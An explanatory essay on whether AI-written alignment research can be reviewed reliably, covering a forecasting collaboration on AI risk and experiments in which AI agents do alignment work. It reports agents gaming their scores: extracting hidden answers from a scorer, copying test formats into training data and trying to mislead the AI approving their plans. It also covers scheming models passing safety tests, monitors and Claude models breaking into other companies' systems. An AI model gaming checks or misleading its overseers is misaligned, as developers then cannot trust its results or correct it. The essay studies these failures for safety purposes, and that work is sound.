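In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a question that nobody can settle by experiment, namely how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises the project. The 22 participants included a "concerned" group of experts and a "sceptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They read background material, discussed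 it with the other side and revised their forecasts. The median expert spent 31 hours on the project and the median superforecaster spent 80.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Very powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

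The concerned group's forecast was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. The institute did not think either side had moved substantially towards the other.

It also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To be consistent, a person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a participant puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks there is an even chance of a "yes". If a "yes" would raise the forecast to 25 per cent, a "no" must lower it to 15, because

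0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20.

If a sceptic starts at 0.12 per cent, even a "yes" that increased the forecast tenfold would raise it to only 1.2 per cent. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

The groups agreed that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow, including how quickly AI would transform the world and whether people would be able to respond in time. They understood each other's arguments, and different expectations for the next few years were not the main reason they disagreed. Timing explains part of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

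The rest seems to come from a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics thought that great changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect, and that an extraordinary prediction needs extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than ourselves was plainly dangerous, so they wanted evidence that it would be safe. Neither side could cite a result that would settle who had the burden of proof.

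The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how experts in general would respond. It does suggest that more hours of discussion will do little to resolve this kind of dispute.

### Do alignment proposals meet the conditions for success?

The first condition is an agreed test, and parts of some proposals have one. The claim that a monitor catches 90 per cent of new sabotage attempts, for example, is as open to refutation as a cryptographer's claim about security. ARC's builder–breaker game also defines what a counterexample is, but ARC itself had to judge whether each proposed counterexample was plausible. There is not yet a test that both sides would accept for claims about the goals of future models.

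Without such a test, even a willing theorist is hard to persuade. *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration on a purely philosophical question, makes this point about theoretical disputes. It also reports finding no earlier philosophy article that used a rigorous version of the method, so researchers who disagree about the theory of alignment will have few examples to follow.

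Feedback is quick when a proposal concerns an existing model, since an attack on a monitor can succeed or fail within days. For future systems, feedback may come too late. Critics can attack smaller versions in the meantime, but SIKE survived for years before it was broken, so a proposal that withstands every attack people have tried may still fail.

Sincere critics are the easiest condition to meet. Alignment researchers disagree deeply about which plans could work, as the judges of the AI-Plans contest did, so nobody needs to assign a colleague to play the sceptic. Choosing the critics is harder, because a company that picks only friendly assessors, or a sponsor that picks only pessimists, can largely decide the outcome beforehand, as the organisers of Team B did. A better panel would include critics who expect the proposal to fail for different reasons and some who expect it to work. Before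 the review, each could write down which findings over the next few years would change their mind, and by how much.

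## Does review still work when AI systems write the proposals?

One leading plan for aligning very capable AI is to have AI systems do more and more of the research. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment within four years. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, outlines their plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a plan like this could lead developers to release a dangerous system they believe is safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research tries to deceive them.

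### A wrong assessment without sabotage

In one version of the plan to automate alignment research, copies of one model, Agent N, work with people on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. They produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases Agent N+1 and has it work on aligning Agent N+2. People do less of the research with each generation.

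Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains an error nobody has noticed. They assume that the first agent is not scheming, and they set aside the possibility that the research fails and everyone knows it.

They expect such errors in what they call hard-to-supervise tasks. These are "fuzzy" tasks, which lack the clear criteria for success that proving a theorem has, and people judge the results systematically wrongly. Asking more people may therefore only produce more of the same wrong answers. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. Judging how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour in real use is a hard-to-supervise task.

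Physicists once made a mistake like this about the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Most accepted it without good evidence and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers will have time to correct a similar mistake. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The break-ins by Claude models described earlier support both views. Anthropic learned from them and improved its tests, but only after its models had entered other companies' systems.

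### Why reviewers might miss more

Reviewers already miss some of human researchers' mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI systems' mistakes will be harder to find, partly because developers train these systems on human approval. Suppose an agent makes 90 mistakes that reviewers can see and 10 that they cannot. Training removes 81 of the visible ones and none of the others. The work now has 19 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers who find every visible mistake catch only 9 of the 19, or 47 per cent, down from 90 per cent. Training could also add hidden mistakes if an agent learns that a persuasive write-up wins approval with less effort than a sound experiment.

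Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as revealing a test's purpose in its file name. Reviewers can learn to look for this. Subtle features of the writing that could let a model detect that another AI wrote the test are harder to guard against, because a human reader may not notice them.

Copies of one model are likely to make similar choices because they share their training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents that looked for ways to train particular faults out of small models. Of the methods proposed to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those proposed to reduce power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.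 Both approaches dominate the published literature, so human researchers might have converged on them too. As with the AI reviewers discussed earlier, adding more agents may add little variety.

AI systems also produce a great deal of work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Reviewers with many AI-written papers to read may check each one less carefully, and connections between the papers become harder to trace. If an agent also invents the measure of success, a flaw in that measure affects every later project that tries to improve the score.

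An alignment solution for a system much more intelligent than people may depend on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. Reviewers could then check only how well the agent that proposed it had done on other problems.

### Sound papers with a shared weakness

Sound papers can still mislead when combined, as in the first section's example of ten papers that all depend on one theory. A fuller calculation shows why writing more papers may not help.

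Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes. All the tests assume that a scheming model will reveal itself in some measurable way, and this assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each test independently catches a schemer half the time. If it is wrong, no test ever does. A schemer therefore passes any single test with probability

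0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

Each paper can report that figure correctly. But a reader who treats *n* papers as independent will conclude that a schemer passes all the tests with probability 0.55ⁿ, when the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1. The table shows the probability that a model is scheming after it has passed every test.

| Number of papers | Treating the papers as independent | Allowing for the shared assumption |
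|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the calculation that assumes independence understates the risk by a factor of about 40. Another thousand papers of the same kind would leave the true risk at 2.4 per cent, but one paper that tested the shared assumption could change it substantially.

In practice, nobody gives the reviewer a list of the assumptions that papers share, and these links between papers can change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. A developer could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

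### When flawed proposals keep coming

Cheap proposals create another problem, even for a good review process. Suppose review stops 80 per cent of flawed proposals, and agents submit ten independent flawed ones. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

To bring this below 5 per cent, review would have to stop about 99.5 per cent of flawed proposals. Even then, the chance that at least one of a hundred flawed proposals would pass is 39 per cent.

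If all ten proposals contain the same flaw, and reviewers either catch it in all of them or in none, the chance that any pass is only 20 per cent. But if one passes, all ten do, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

A developer also needs to know how likely an approved proposal is to be flawed, which depends on what share of the agents' submissions are flawed. Suppose reviewers approve every sound proposal and about a fifth of flawed ones. If 5 sound and 10 flawed proposals arrive, reviewers approve about 7, of which 2 are flawed. If the agents submit another 90 flawed proposals and no sound ones, reviewers who are just as accurate as before approve about 25 in total, of which 20 are flawed.

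Some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might give it a better score. One called this "just a lottery". The researchers note that their own headline results are biased upwards because they report the best of about 150 attempts for each fault.

A complete record of attempts helps reviewers, who can then discount the best of 150 attempts more heavily than the best of three. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its score, and could not edit the paper afterwards. This kept them from inventing a justification for whatever happened to work. A developer could apply the same rule to whole proposals and keep a log of those that reviewers rejected.

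### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's answer to many of these worries is that people can check research they could not have produced. This was one of five reasons for optimism he listed in a 2022 essay, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Another was that researchers only have to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

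Checking work is not always easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. Both examples came up in Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he said that what matters is whether checking is easier for the tasks we care about. He claimed that it is for academic research, including alignment research.

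*A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 proposal for automating alignment research, argues that evaluating research is easier than producing it. A commenter objected that searching for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Leike's claim could still hold for ordinary research, whose authors are mostly not selected for their ability to mislead, but it may stop being true once developers train a system to win the approval of the people who check its work.

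Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed about alignment for years. Yudkowsky believes that both of them are sincere, yet other people still cannot tell who is right, so he sees little hope that they could judge the arguments of an alien mind that might be lying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this objection in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, but he thinks that whether review works depends on the kind of research.

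| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Reducing how often a model flatters users | Measure it again |
| Ordinary science | Experiments on how a model works internally | Test predictions, repeat experiments, check the mathematics |
| Conceptual work | The original 2018 proposal for debate, before anyone could test it | Think and argue about it |

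Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about ordinary science because people have a good record of judging it. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where they can argue for decades without an experiment to settle the question. He therefore suggests automating experimental work first. Large numbers of AI systems could then test methods of oversight, and people could use the best methods to check conceptual work.

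He also distinguishes checking a result from checking the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's work partly because we know the colleague was trying to get it right. For an AI author, the equivalent evidence would come from testing it on problems with known answers and studying its internal workings. This evidence matters most when the result is hard to judge.

Bowkis and colleagues would reply that experiments also depend on judgement. An agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a test for them and decide what the answers mean. Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that aligning an AI researcher of top human ability will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is wrong, people would need AI help with the work they are worst at checking,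 before they had an AI they could trust to do it.

### Agents with a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on work of the easiest kind to check. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed:

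(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent closes 15 of those points, so it scores 15/20, or 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and scored 0.23. AI agents scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

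The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction, submitting again and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but the researchers kept finding new tricks after blocking the old ones.

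This experiment gives Leike's side some support. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than it would have taken to devise their own. They expect understanding and verifying solutions to become harder if developers reward agents only for results. They also think the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests of them.

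Chen and colleagues' August experiment covered ten faults, including deception and reward hacking. For each one, the agents tried to improve a model on three to five public tests at once. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve results on even one test got zero. For all ten faults, the best-scoring methods also improved results on another test that the agents never saw.

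For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. But unlike the agents, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, so the study does not present this as a direct comparison.

In a small version of the step from Agent N to Agent N+1, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten faults, so it gives little evidence about any others the model might have.

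A monitor checked all 1,601 runs for cheating and flagged 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method. In 10, they had copied the format of the tests into their training data, and in 8 they had tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. Some runs fall into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method.

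The 39 runs include only those the monitor recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case, so it may have overlooked some of the same things in both roles. The researchers add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues originally titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. The current title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the text now refers to tests specified in advance. The narrower wording is more accurate because fallible humans still choose the tests, and an agent has no score to improve for a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

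### Agents without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

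They rejected both, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them too soon. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

An AI reviewer that read the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the worst ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and claiming less. We cannot tell from this whether the AI reviewer was any good, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

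The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The reviewers' scores were low enough that these biases probably did not decide the outcome, but two papers are too few for a general conclusion.

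The experiment gives only limited support to Bowkis and colleagues, who fear convincing papers with hidden errors. The papers in the experiment convinced neither expert, and the researchers found no significant attempt to cheat. But the experts had spent months on the same questions, and reviewers of an alignment proposal usually don't have that preparation.

One of the mistakes would be especially dangerous in a safety assessment. An agent tried a handful of ways to detect changed data from a model's internal signals, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that looked for scheming in a handful of ways and concluded there was none would make the same leap, and a developer eager to release the model would have less reason to object.

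### Training for work that people cannot mark

Bowkis and colleagues see training an agent on similar tasks that people can mark, and relying on the skill to carry over, as one of the two main ways to get reliable work on hard-to-supervise tasks. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. Anthropic has a related hope for its April experiment. If agents find a general way to train strong models from weak supervision, Anthropic could use that method to teach the agents to judge fuzzier research.

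The objection is that nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task, which was the original difficulty. Wen and colleagues needed the correct answers to see that one of their methods failed on code. If the existing honesty tests do not measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned the wrong thing. A good theory of how models generalise would help by letting developers predict where a skill would carry over.

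The alternative is to improve the oversight, for instance by dividing a hard question into parts that people can judge. Debate is one such method, and training with it has made a model less likely to exploit its judge on mathematics problems. Dividing a question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still be hard. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real one, which experts could disagree about as much as the original question.

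Someone also has to combine the answers. Existing methods work best when the conclusion follows logically from the parts, but in a safety assessment each part yields a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another in ways that are hard to trace. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People would have less to check and fewer hidden dependencies to consider, although an assumption shared by all the original papers could survive in the new studies.

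Researchers can test these methods on questions that only experts can answer. They can also use research finished after a model's training data ends, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues did. In both cases somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can tell whether a method helps a weaker judge, but not how far it will keep working once the research is beyond every human expert.
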